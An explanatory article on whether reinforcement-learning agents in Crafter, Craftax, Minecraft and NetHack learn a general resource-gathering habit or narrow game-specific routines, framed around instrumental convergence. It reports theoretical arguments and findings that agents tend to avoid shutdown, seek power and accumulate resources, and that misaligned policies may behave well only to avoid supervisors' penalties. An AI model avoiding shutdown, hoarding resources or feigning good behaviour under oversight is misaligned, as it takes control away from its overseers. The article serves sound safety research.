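# Resource gathering in crafting and survival games: do trained agents learn a general habit or a game-specific routine?

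## How crafting and survival environments work

Crafting and survival games are computer games in which a player starts with little or nothing, gathers materials, and turns them into tools that let the player collect materials that were previously out of reach. Hunger and monsters threaten the player throughout. Minecraft is the best-known example. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Researchers in this field have trained agents in Minecraft and in smaller games modelled on it because players need long preparation before they can obtain anything valuable.

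An agent that does well in such a game has learned to collect resources, but researchers disagree about what else it has learned. It may have acquired a general gathering habit, which is a tendency to collect resources across different goals, including goals that do not require them. Or it may have acquired only a gathering routine, which is a sequence of collecting behaviour tied to one game, its recipes and its reward. The difference matters to people who study AI risk because of a claim called instrumental convergence, which holds that many different final goals make the same means worth pursuing, so a capable agent might gather resources whatever its final goal. Much of the disagreement depends on which actions a game rewards and which it makes compulsory, and the rules determine both.

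### Reinforcement learning in brief

An agent trains over many episodes, each one a play of the game from start to finish. At every step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, which in crafting games is usually zero. The policy is the learned rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward per episode.

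Many algorithms also learn a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come from a given state. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, give a definition that, spelled out term by term, comes to

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $r_1$ is the reward at the next step, $r_2$ is the reward at the step after that, and so on, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows its policy from $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting Naderi and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%. The neural network that computes the estimate is called the critic.

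Through the value function, an agent can learn to collect materials that earn no reward themselves but help it obtain something that does. Suppose a second log earns nothing but brings the agent closer to a pickaxe, which earns a point. Once the value function reflects this connection, its estimate of future reward rises when the agent takes the log, and the algorithm strengthens the action that led there.

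### Crafter

In *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, Hafner (2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It runs fast enough on a single graphics processor for an experiment to finish within a day. The world is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with grassland, forests, lakes, and mountains that contain caves, ores and lava. The program generates a new world for every episode, so an agent cannot rely on a memorised sequence of moves.

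In Crafter, the maps change from one world to the next, but the recipes and rewards stay the same. An agent that succeeds on maps it has never seen has shown that its gathering carries over to new landscapes. Ordinary Crafter scores don't measure whether it would carry over to new goals.

The agent sees a small colour image of the nine by seven cells around the player, with the inventory drawn underneath. It has to learn to read the inventory from the image and to remember where it last saw a lake once it is out of view. It has 17 actions: doing nothing, four moves, sleeping, four actions that place an object (stone, table, furnace or sapling), six that make a tool, and one that interacts with whatever is in front of the player, such as cutting down a tree, drinking from a lake or hitting a zombie. Trying to make something without the required materials has no effect.

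The player has four levels to maintain: health, food, water and rest. The last three fall over time. Eating a cow or a ripe plant restores food, drinking restores water and sleeping restores rest. Health drains when any of these three reaches zero. It slowly recovers, up to a maximum of 9, when the player isn't hungry, thirsty or tired. Zombies roam the grassland and skeletons shoot arrows in the caves. At night the image turns dark and noisy and more zombies appear, so sleeping in the open is dangerous. Trained agents sometimes wall themselves in. The episode ends when health reaches zero, when the player walks into lava, or after 10,000 steps.

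Hafner defines 22 achievements in Crafter. Seven are for collecting wood, stone, coal, iron, diamond, a sapling and a drink of water. Four are for placing something, and six are for making a pickaxe or a sword out of wood, stone or iron. The remaining five are for eating a cow, eating a grown plant, defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton, and waking up after sleep. Because 17 of the 22 involve collecting, placing or making things, anyone who cites Crafter as evidence that agents are inclined to gather has to account for this.

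### What Crafter pays for

The agent receives +1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. This is a milestone reward, given for reaching an intermediate step, so collecting a second log or eating a second meal adds nothing. The agent also loses 0.1 for every health point lost and gains 0.1 for every point regained, but dying brings no separate penalty. Because the agent starts in full health and can only regain what it has lost, the health rewards never total more than zero over an episode, and the highest possible return is 22.

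Return is not the figure that researchers are supposed to report. Hafner asks for the success rate $s_i$ of each achievement, which is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocked it at least once, and combines the $N = 22$ rates into one score:

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1$$

This is a geometric mean, shifted by one so that a single zero does not make the product zero. It favours rare successes. An agent that goes from never finding a diamond to finding one in 1% of episodes adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the sum of logarithms. An agent that improves at collecting wood from 90% to 95% adds about 0.05, roughly a thirteenth as much, although this improvement raises the average return by five times as much.

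The score and the return can therefore rank agents differently. In Hafner's tests, an algorithm called Rainbow had a higher return than proximal policy optimization, or PPO (5.0 against 4.2), but a lower score (4.3% against 4.6%). The training algorithm optimizes only the reward. The success rates cover every episode within a budget of one million steps, including the clumsy early ones, so a Crafter score reflects how fast an agent learned as much as how well it plays in the end.

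### From the first log to the diamond

A game's tech tree sets out which materials and tools a player needs before obtaining others. In Crafter, the longest branch ends at the diamond. Hafner gives the order but not the quantities. *AgentKit* (2024), which describes a system for organising the reasoning of language models and tests it on Crafter, points out this omission and says that a table requires two wood and a furnace four stone. *Mars* (2024), which builds altered versions of the game, reproduces the original configuration settings with the same two numbers and adds the tool recipes.

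1. Collect wood from trees, which needs no tool.
2. Place a table (2 wood).
3. Standing near the table, make a wooden pickaxe (1 wood).
4. Mine stone with it.
5. Near a table, make a stone pickaxe (1 wood, 1 stone).
6. Place a furnace (4 stone), close enough to a table to use both at once.
7. Mine coal.
8. Mine iron, which takes the stone pickaxe.
9. Near both table and furnace, make an iron pickaxe (1 wood, 1 coal, 1 iron).
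10. Find a diamond and mine it with the iron pickaxe.

Agents can collect coal before step 7. In Hafner's paper, one of his agents collected coal in 14.7% of episodes but made a stone pickaxe in 0.2%, so coal cannot require a stone pickaxe, although Naderi and colleagues write at one point that it does.

Published counts of the tree's depth also differ. *AgentKit* reports seven levels, and *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports up to eight. The difference may only be whether one counts items or the steps between them. The chain wood, table, wooden pickaxe, stone, stone pickaxe, iron, iron pickaxe, diamond has eight items and seven steps.

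Each of the ten stages unlocks an achievement, so completing the route earns 10 points. The player must collect thirteen items along the way (five wood, five stone, one coal, one iron and one diamond), but only the first of each kind earns a point. The other four logs and four stones are useful only for what the player can build with them. Crafter's designer therefore rewards the first log directly, while the agent has to learn the value of the others. The dispute about habits should treat these two cases separately.

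The same arithmetic gives a rough measure of need. A player who wants all six tools, one table and one furnace must gather 8 wood, 6 stone, 2 coal and 2 iron. Stone can also block an arrow or close off a cave, so a few extra stones don't amount to hoarding. The quantities depend on the version of the game. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a larger game of the same family in which a table still requires two wood but a furnace requires one stone. Three spare stones in that game would be most of what a furnace requires in the first, so an experimenter has to check which rules the agent was trained under before calling them surplus.

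### Scores in 2021 and since

Hafner trained three agents with the reward, ten times each. DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game and practises inside it, scored 10.0%. PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, scored 4.6%, and Rainbow, which learns the value of each action, scored 4.3%. Choosing actions at random scored 1.6%. Five human experts, who had read the instructions and practised for some hours, scored 50.5% over 100 episodes. They unlocked all 22 achievements in only five of those episodes and found a diamond in twelve.

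He also trained two agents with no reward from the game, only an internal bonus for novelty or for information. They scored 2.0% and 2.1%, barely above chance. But they collected wood in nearly half of their episodes, compared with 24.4% for random play, and placed a table about four times as often. Curiosity alone evidently leads to some gathering, though it doesn't get agents as far as mining.

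Those figures are out of date. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, keeps a copy of Crafter's project page with a scoreboard that was current in January 2024. Among agents that learned from the reward within one million steps, Curious Replay led with 19.4%, ahead of DreamerV3 with 14.5%. PPO's score had risen from 4.6% to 15.6% with a different neural network. SPRING scored 27.3% without any training in the game, using a language model that was given the text of Hafner's paper.

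The larger change came from a faster version of the game. In 2024 Michael Matthews and colleagues released Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that keeps its rules and runs 250 times faster, according to *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*. Naderi and colleagues used it to train a standard PPO agent for 100 billion steps, 100,000 times as many as the original benchmark allowed. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each kind of player completed each stage of the route to the diamond. The first three columns of figures come from Hafner and the last two from Naderi and colleagues.

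| Stage | Random play | DreamerV2, 1 million steps | Human experts | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 100 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 92.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Place table | 4.4 | 85.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Make wooden pickaxe | 0.3 | 59.6 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Collect stone | 0.0 | 42.7 | 100 | 97.4 | 100 |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.2 | 78 | 92.8 | 100 |
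| Place furnace | 0.0 | 1.8 | 32 | 94.1 | 100 |
| Collect coal | 0.0 | 14.7 | 86 | 85.6 | 100 |
| Collect iron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53 | 76.5 | 100 |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26 | 35.3 | 94.4 |
| Collect diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12 | 0.7 | 41.7 |

By Hafner's formula, the PPO agent's success rates at the end of training give a score of about 92%, far above the human score of 50.5%. This comparison favors the agent because it covers only the end of training and because the agent read the game's state as symbols instead of working it out from an image. The agent's final success rates also seem to come from few episodes, since they all fit counts out of 36. Naderi and colleagues got a more reliable figure by running the same agent, after 10 billion steps, for 10,000 new episodes. It found a diamond in 35.0% of them, still about three times the experts' rate.

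Eating a home-grown plant was the other achievement the PPO agent learned late. It had never done so at 100 million steps, but did so in 52.8% of episodes by the end of training. This is probably partly because a sapling takes hundreds of steps to ripen, and at a discount factor of 0.99 a reward that far off counts for almost nothing when the agent plants it.

Researchers no longer test Crafter agents on the same step budget, so no single figure counts as the best score. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) compares agents at 10 million frames. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) scores language-model agents by the fraction of the 22 achievements they unlock within 2,000 actions, which is a different measure from the Crafter score. A weak result from 2021 may reflect only a short training run, and an agent that never reached iron gives no evidence of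 how it would act with more iron than it needs.

### Craftax, Minecraft and NetHack

Craftax proper is the larger successor, which Matthews and colleagues released with the fast rewrite. It adds dungeon floors below the surface, with new creatures, materials and equipment. The rules in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* include its fire trees and ice shrubs, which yield wood like ordinary trees; its metal and gem deposits, which need progressively stronger pickaxes; and its torches, which light a small area for the rest of the episode. Under these rules, a sapling ripens after 600 steps, restores four units of food, and then regrows. The longer technology tree puts more stages between the first pickaxe and the last reward, and gives an agent more kinds of items to carry.

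Minecraft is harder to work with. The agent sees a three-dimensional world in the first person and acts through controls much like a player's keyboard and mouse, so cutting down one tree takes a long series of accurate actions. Most researchers connect their agents to the game with software such as MineRL, which William Guss and colleagues introduced in 2019. When Hafner designed Crafter, he judged that Minecraft was too complex for the methods available at the time, ran slowly and lacked a clear measure of success. Agents have since obtained diamonds in Minecraft.

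Two of MineRL's tasks reward wood gathering differently. In Treechop, as MineRL's *General Information* describes it, the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe, receives +1 for every log, and finishes when it has 64. Wood is in effect a terminal goal, something pursued for its own sake, so an agent that piles up logs is doing what it is rewarded for. In the diamond task, the agent starts with nothing and has to work through the tech tree. The standard version rewards each item on the way once, from 1 point for the first log to 1,024 for the diamond. Wood is now mainly an instrumental goal, pursued because it helps to achieve something else, though the first log still earns a point. If an agent from either task kept chopping trees when it no longer had a use for them, an observer would need to know how it had been rewarded before interpreting the behavior.

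NetHack, a text-based game from the 1980s, differs from crafting games in that agents can earn reward without working through a series of recipes. The character explores a randomly generated dungeon, where it needs food to avoid starving and weapons and armour to survive the more dangerous monsters further down. It gets most of its equipment by finding it, buying it or taking it from dead monsters. The NetHack Learning Environment, which Heinrich Küttler and colleagues published in 2020, turns the game into a testbed for agents. In its main task, the reward is the increase in the game's own score. Gold adds to that score directly, while a loaf of bread or a helmet helps only by keeping the character alive long enough to earn more.

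A player in Crafter can never get stone without first gathering wood, whereas a player in NetHack can go down the stairs without picking anything up, though they will probably die soon after. An agent that learned to stock up in NetHack would be better evidence of a general habit than any agent that learned to collect diamonds, because NetHack's designers didn't make each item a requirement for getting the next. But the agent would have to learn much else first. Hafner notes that NetHack requires extensive knowledge of particular items and their effects, even from human players, and that the original experiments ran for a billion steps. An agent that leaves a good helmet on the floor may have no inclination to gather, or may just not know what a helmet does.

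## The case that agents learn a general habit of gathering

The case for a general gathering habit combines three claims: resources help with most goals, training reinforces collecting resources more than pursuing the final goal, and the habit outlasts its usefulness. The evidence gets sparser from the first claim to the third. There are theorems about why resources are useful, a few experiments on what is worth rewarding, and one proof about persistence, which concerns a different behaviour.

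### Resources help with most goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Steve Omohundro, 2008) argues that an agent can achieve almost any goal better with more space, time, matter and energy, because every physical action uses them. Under Nick Bostrom's 2012 definition, which is the usual one, a means is convergent if having it would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such means. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses resources as its central example. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that makes diamonds both need matter and energy. Even a machine whose only goal is to keep one button pressed would store energy and build defences around the button.

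Crafter is small enough for an exact count. Suppose someone draws one of the 22 achievements at random and makes it the agent's only goal. As the recipes in *Mars* show, wood goes into the table and all six tools. Stone and iron require pickaxes, and so does coal, for which *SPRING* (2023) lists a wooden one. Following these requirements through the tech tree gives the number of goals for which each material is a means:

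| Material | Achievements that require it as a means | Count | Share of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Table, furnace, placed stone, six tools, and collecting stone, coal, iron and diamond | 13 | 59% |
| Stone | Furnace, placed stone, two stone tools, two iron tools, and collecting iron and diamond | 8 | 36% |
| Coal | Two iron tools and collecting diamond | 3 | 14% |
| Iron | Two iron tools and collecting diamond | 3 | 14% |
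| Sapling | Planting it and eating the ripe plant | 2 | 9% |
| Diamond | None | 0 | 0% |

So a random goal requires wood 59% of the time, or 64% counting the goal of collecting wood itself. Whether that makes wood a convergent means depends on the threshold. Arbital uses an admittedly arbitrary threshold of 90% of goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, paraphrases the idea as saying that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to pursue the means, which is true of wood. The percentage also depends on which goals Crafter's designer chose to list. Without the three swords, the 59% would fall to 53%, or 10 out of 19.

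The count supports gathering some wood, but not as much as possible, because no single achievement requires more than five logs. Arbital also warns that "acquire resources" is much more likely to be convergent than a narrow version such as mining them with pickaxes, because a narrow method usually has alternatives. Crafter has no alternative methods, so training there gives an agent no reason to learn the broad strategy separately from the narrow one.

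### Turner and colleagues' theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wanted to show that the idea doesn't depend on imagining machines as people. They use Markov decision processes, which have a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. Since nobody knows which reward function a future agent will have, they ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

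They define "most" by reassigning a reward function's values to the states in every possible order. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of these reorderings favour it as favour the other. For example, suppose an agent must choose between one room on the left and two on the right, then stay for good in the room it enters, and only the long run counts. If the three rooms carry different rewards, the best room is on the left in a third of the reorderings and on the right in two thirds. Most goals therefore favour going right, because the agent has more rooms to choose from there.

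The general result compares whole futures instead of rooms. If the futures open to an agent after action A include a copy of those open after action B, differing only in which states they pass through, then A tends to be optimal at any discount factor. This holds only if the agent has no other route to the states beyond A and B, and Turner and colleagues concede that few environments have the necessary symmetry. Their main theorem applies to more environments, but only to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited run. These agents tend to end up where they have more long-run options. A shutdown state offers only one, so avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions. In Pac-Man with the usual scoring removed, steering away from a nearby ghost is also optimal under most reward functions.

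Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, across reward functions $R$ drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, of the best result the agent could obtain from there:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the value of state $s$ under an optimal policy. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next, and the fraction converts the total into an amount per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, and a state from which it can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3.

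"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures, but does not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources when the discount factor is close to 1. This doesn't follow automatically from the paper's main theorem, which is easiest to apply to irreversible choices. In Crafter, a player who walks past a tree can turn round, and a player standing beside a tree has nearly the same options as one holding a log, since the log is one action away. Keeping options open is therefore a reason to stay near wood, but a weak reason to stockpile it.

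The theorem also assumes that an agent has a full view and an optimal policy, but Crafter agents see only part of the map and don't play optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relax the optimality requirement. They find similar tendencies in a broad class of "retargetable" decision-makers, which are roughly those that a change of objective can redirect towards the option with more possibilities.

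Tarsney generalises in another direction, from rewards summed over time to any preferences over final outcomes. He proves that an agent with randomly drawn preferences is more likely than not to choose an option that keeps everything the alternative offers and adds something. It is almost certain to choose an option that expands its possibilities in every direction. More money or energy might do that, though Tarsney calls the link to real resources "a bit more tenuous" because it assumes that the resource serves every end. Wood doesn't serve every end, since it is useless to an agent that only wants a drink, and chopping takes time. Tarsney concludes that the convergence claim contains some truth but may predict little without information about the agent's goals. The philosophers Gallow and Thorstad, to whom he partly replies, are more sceptical of the formal case.

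### A shared strategy and a separate drive

None of these results requires an agent to want resources for their own sake. In Arbital's example, almost everyone on a plane has bought a ticket, but they did so because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. Similarly, a strong chess program usually protects its pawns but gives one up when that leads to checkmate.

People often merge the claim that many goals call for the same strategy with the claim that an agent acquires a separate drive to carry it out. Arbital accepts the first claim and says that the strategy needs no separate drive. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar distinction in response to the objection that humans seek power because of their evolutionary history, which AI systems won't share. It answers that the argument relies only on power being useful for pursuing objectives,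 not on machines resembling humans.

The two claims lead to different predictions when gathering doesn't help. An agent asked to find water will walk past the trees if it gathers only as a strategy, but will stop to chop them if it has a separate drive to gather. A general gathering habit by definition extends to goals that don't need the materials, so it is much closer to a drive, and the theorems can't establish it even if they are sound.

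Arbital's argument is mostly about an ideal planner, but it allows an exception. Natural selection acted for a long time on organisms that learned by reinforcement before any of them could plan, and it left their descendants with independent drives for things that had merely been useful. Humans, for example, are curious about facts they will never use. Agents trained by algorithms such as PPO also learn by reinforcement without explicit planning, so they resemble these organisms more than the ideal planner. This is the best argument for expecting a general habit, but it needs an explanation of how training would produce one.

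### How training could favour the means

Agents get far more practice at gathering materials than at using them. Naderi and colleagues' PPO agent was already collecting wood in every episode when it had barely begun to find diamonds. Hafner notes that players have to repeat several early tasks, including collecting common materials, to progress.

The rewards for wood also arrive sooner. Park, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *CrafterDojo*, observe that a player can place a table, make a wooden pickaxe and make a wooden sword within three steps. An agent with four logs that has unlocked none of these is therefore three steps from three points. With a discount factor of 0.99, those points are worth $1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97$, while a diamond hundreds of steps away is worth almost nothing. The critic can learn that logs lead to reward long before the agent has seen a diamond.

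An agent loses little by collecting surplus logs. If it is already facing a tree, taking one more log uses about one step, which reduces the value of all later rewards by 1%. If those rewards are worth 3 points, the delay loses 0.03 points, so the extra log is worth taking if it has even a 4% chance of earning an additional point soon. Some of the surplus is a sensible reserve. But because an extra log makes so little difference, training puts little pressure on the agent to stop at exactly the right number.

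*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the stronger claim that, in much more capable systems, training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. In its account, a policy with misaligned goals behaves well because it expects supervisors to penalise it otherwise, and the reward it earns strengthens those goals. A Crafter agent has no supervisor to mislead, so the corresponding argument is simply that reward strengthens what the agent was doing beforehand, which was often gathering.

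An agent that pursues a means for its own sake can also achieve the end better than one that pursues the end directly. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) showed this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* by separating the measure they used to judge an agent from the reward they used to train it. They judged a simulated animal by its fitness, defined as how much it ate in its lifetime, and searched for the reward function that made it eat the most.

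In one experiment, the animal lived on a grid of 36 cells with two boxes. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the animal ate it on the step after opening the box. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one favoured opening boxes as well as eating. When food was available throughout, the best function gave a hungry animal 0.1 or 0.2 points while one box was half open and slightly less than zero otherwise. Animals with this reward ran back and forth between the boxes. Those with the best function that rewarded only eating mostly waited beside one box.

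In another version, there was no food for the first half of the animal's life. The best reward function again favoured opening boxes, so the animal practised before there was any food and was ready when food appeared. Some other reward functions led animals to keep both boxes open even more often, but those animals didn't take the time to eat.

A foraging experiment produced a larger difference. A worm lay at the end of one of three corridors, and the animal could see it only when standing on it. When the animal ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of a different corridor. The animal planned using a model that wrongly treated its current observation as all it needed to know. When Singh and colleagues rewarded it only for eating, it got stuck expecting food where it had found some before, and it ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. An animal that moved at random ate 60.5. The best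 reward function gave nearly seven times as much weight to actions the animal hadn't taken recently as to eating, and with it the animal ate 408.7 worms.

Singh and colleagues attribute the benefit to the agents' limitations. In the box experiment, an animal that lived long enough in an unchanging world could have learned the best behaviour from a simple reward for eating. The argument for substitute goals therefore weakens as agents become better learners. An outside search chose the reward functions in these experiments, much as evolution might, whereas a Crafter agent learns under a reward that its designer has fixed. The experiments therefore show that a drive towards a means to a goal can be useful, but not that ordinary training creates one.

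### Whether the habit would persist

Psychologists distinguish rewards that evolution built in from incentives that an animal learns. According to Singh and colleagues, a learned incentive fades unless the original reward keeps following it, while the opportunity to explore stays appealing without that pairing. The value that an agent's critic assigns to each log after the first is a learned incentive, so it should fade with further training in a world where logs led to no reward. But researchers usually stop training before they test an agent, so its policy stays fixed even when the wood it gathers is useless.

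In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) analyse what such an agent would do in a new situation. They call a goal training-compatible if the agent's behaviour during training was optimal for that goal. Several goals can qualify at once. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fitted two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in conditions that differ from training.

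In the situation that Krakovna and Kramar study, an agent can either shut down or do something else. Suppose that shutting down is best under some training-compatible goal. The agent can visit the shutdown state only once, but it can return repeatedly to certain other states, so the shutdown state must carry a higher reward than any of them. Now swap its reward with that of one of these other states. Since the agent visited neither in training, the altered goal is still training-compatible, and it favours avoiding shutdown. If there are $n$ states available for the swap, every goal that favours shutdown has at least $n$ counterparts that favour avoiding it. Among the goals that favour one or the other,

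$$\text{share that favour avoiding shutdown} \;\ge\; \frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is one half when $n = 1$ and 90% when $n = 9$.

The proof applies to trained agents rather than only to agents that are optimal for a known reward, but it needs several assumptions:

- The agent has learned a goal, and its behaviour in training was optimal for it.
- Training selects that goal at random from the compatible ones, with equal probability.
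- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and no reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high enough for repeated visits to a state to outweigh a single one.
- The agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

Equal probability is a strong assumption, because real training may favour some compatible goals over others. The result also concerns shutdown and doesn't carry over directly to gathering, because an agent that leaves the wood alone, unlike one that shuts down, keeps acting and can return for it later.

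The idea of training-compatible goals is still useful for Crafter. Every ordinary episode rewards all 22 achievements, so wood is always worth having at the start. The agent's early behaviour would fit either collecting logs to make tools or wanting a few logs for their own sake. Successful training would rule out wanting as many logs as possible, because an agent with that goal would keep chopping when it should be looking for iron.

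Recordings of strong agents support the same conclusion. Park and colleagues trained a "Survival" expert and a "Gathering" expert for 10 billion steps each under different rewards, then recorded 20,000 episodes averaging 7,887 steps. The agents did nothing in about half of the recorded steps. They spent some of that time sleeping or sheltering from monsters, and the figure combines both agents. Even so, agents that had learned to gather without limit would probably have spent more of that time collecting.

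If a designer instead gave the agent one random achievement as its goal in each episode, training would discourage the habit more directly. Fourteen of the 22 goals would involve wood, including the goal of collecting it. The other eight would not, so in more than a third of episodes every stop at a tree would waste time. A general habit is most likely to persist when nearly all the training goals require the resource, since the agent has little experience of doing without it. Langosco and colleagues tested a similar case. They trained agents to open chests when keys were scarce, then gave them more keys than they could use.

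## The case that agents learn only routines fitted to the game

An agent can complete every step towards collecting a diamond in Crafter without having learned that materials are worth having. It could follow a short list of rules that are tied to what is on the screen and don't refer to means, goals or future needs. For example, it could chop when it is beside a tree and short of wood, place a table when it has enough wood and no table is in view, and mine stone when it is beside stone and has a pickaxe.

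Some researchers expect training to produce something like this list. A separate objection is that the games couldn't reveal a more general habit even if agents had one, because designers put gathering on every path to reward. Philosophers have also criticized the theorems about power, disputing different steps between "resources are useful" and "agents will collect them".

### What reward does to a policy

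Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents don't generally aim at reward. Instead, reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to run again in similar situations. In one of his examples, a person presses a reward button each time a machine puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen rules that were active at the time, such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it", but not a desire for button presses, because no thought about the button came before the reward.

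The essay covers policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In a simple version of these methods, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ after an action by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

$\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change in $\theta$ that raises it. The advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how much better the action turned out than the agent's average in that state, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The formula includes the state, the action and the result, but not why the result occurred. If chopping beside a tree turned out well, the agent becomes more likely to do it again.

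Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for reward, it must produce agents that seek reward. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. If the goal is the only red object in a room, an agent that heads for red objects does as well as one that heads for the goal. In Crafter, an agent always chops trees before it places a table, so the reward for the table can strengthen a goal of building tables, a preference for logs or a simple response to trees.

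Research on overfitting also supports this view. A policy overfits when it relies on details of its training that are missing elsewhere. In 2018 Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on fixed sets of CoinRun levels, and even agents that had practised on thousands of levels did worse on new ones. Crafter's new maps avoid this problem, but the recipes, the look of a tree and the list of achievements never change, so a policy can rely on them without doing worse in training.

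Behaviour that looks like greed can also come from a narrow routine. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions an agent that Rohin Shah and colleagues described in 2022. It learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, by chopping as fast as possible. In new environments, the same rule led to deforestation. A simple routine of chopping any tree it sees explains this behaviour as well as a drive to accumulate wood does.

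Turner's essay doesn't support the stronger claim that agents learn nothing general, because he expects training to build on distinctions that a network already makes. For example, someone who runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals, not just from bears. The formula also uses the same parameters for every state, so an update made beside one tree changes the response to anything the network represents in a similar way. It is still unclear whether a network that has only ever seen Crafter represents "useful material" separately from trees, stone and coal.

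The range of training tasks also matters. Turner notes that when an agent trains on many kinds of task, each task strengthens its own specialized skills only narrowly, while all of them can strengthen whatever they share. He is writing about reward-seeking, but the point applies to gathering too. An agent trained on a hundred games with different materials would be more likely to learn a general rule about collecting than one trained on Crafter alone. Turner's essay disputes a claim about reward and leaves room for agents that pursue things as a means to other goals. He even relies on instrumental convergence when he argues that a capable agent would avoid changes to its values because they would interfere with its current ones.

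The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the writer gwern to the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. Even if he is right, this doesn't help the case for a general gathering habit, because an agent that aimed at reward would chop trees only while that led to reward.

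### Games that require gathering

The design objection is about evidence. Suppose someone is undecided between a general habit and a gathering routine, and then watches an agent collect wood. By Bayes' rule, the observation changes the odds by a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{habit} \mid \text{gathers})}{P(\text{routine} \mid \text{gathers})} = \frac{P(\text{gathers} \mid \text{habit})}{P(\text{gathers} \mid \text{routine})} \times \frac{P(\text{habit})}{P(\text{routine})}$$

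An agent that finds a diamond in Crafter must have collected at least thirteen items, whether it learned a general gathering habit or a routine specific to the game. Among agents that find diamonds, collecting those items therefore has a probability of 1 under either explanation and doesn't change the odds between them. Finding more diamonds or getting a higher score doesn't change the odds either.

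When agents are rewarded directly for gathering, as in MineRL's Treechop task, gathering is a terminal goal and can't be an example of instrumental convergence. The same problem would arise if someone tried to demonstrate convergence by putting two StarCraft programs on one map and rewarding each for every unit of resources it gathered. If the programs fought over territory, the fighting would be instrumental, since controlling territory would let the programs gather more. But a single reward can't show convergence. An experimenter would need to train agents on several goals and find that they all pursued the same means.

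The example sets the bar for convergence too high in another way. Agents with many different goals would show convergence if each gathered five logs because the logs helped, even if none of them took over the map.

Those who think agents learn a general habit have two good replies. First, designers didn't invent the need for materials. If Omohundro is right about resources, a game in which most achievements need wood may be a fair model of a world in which most projects need supplies. Second, if compulsory gathering trains agents to collect things they don't need, the agents have a real habit even though the game's rules caused it.

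The objection therefore rules out using gathering that the game requires as evidence of a general habit, but agents may still have learned one. Gathering that an agent could have skipped, or that continues after it has what it needs, is still informative.

### Gallow on the cost of gathering

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts that some resources would probably be valuable to have, but argues that it doesn't follow that an agent will pursue them. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he writes, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

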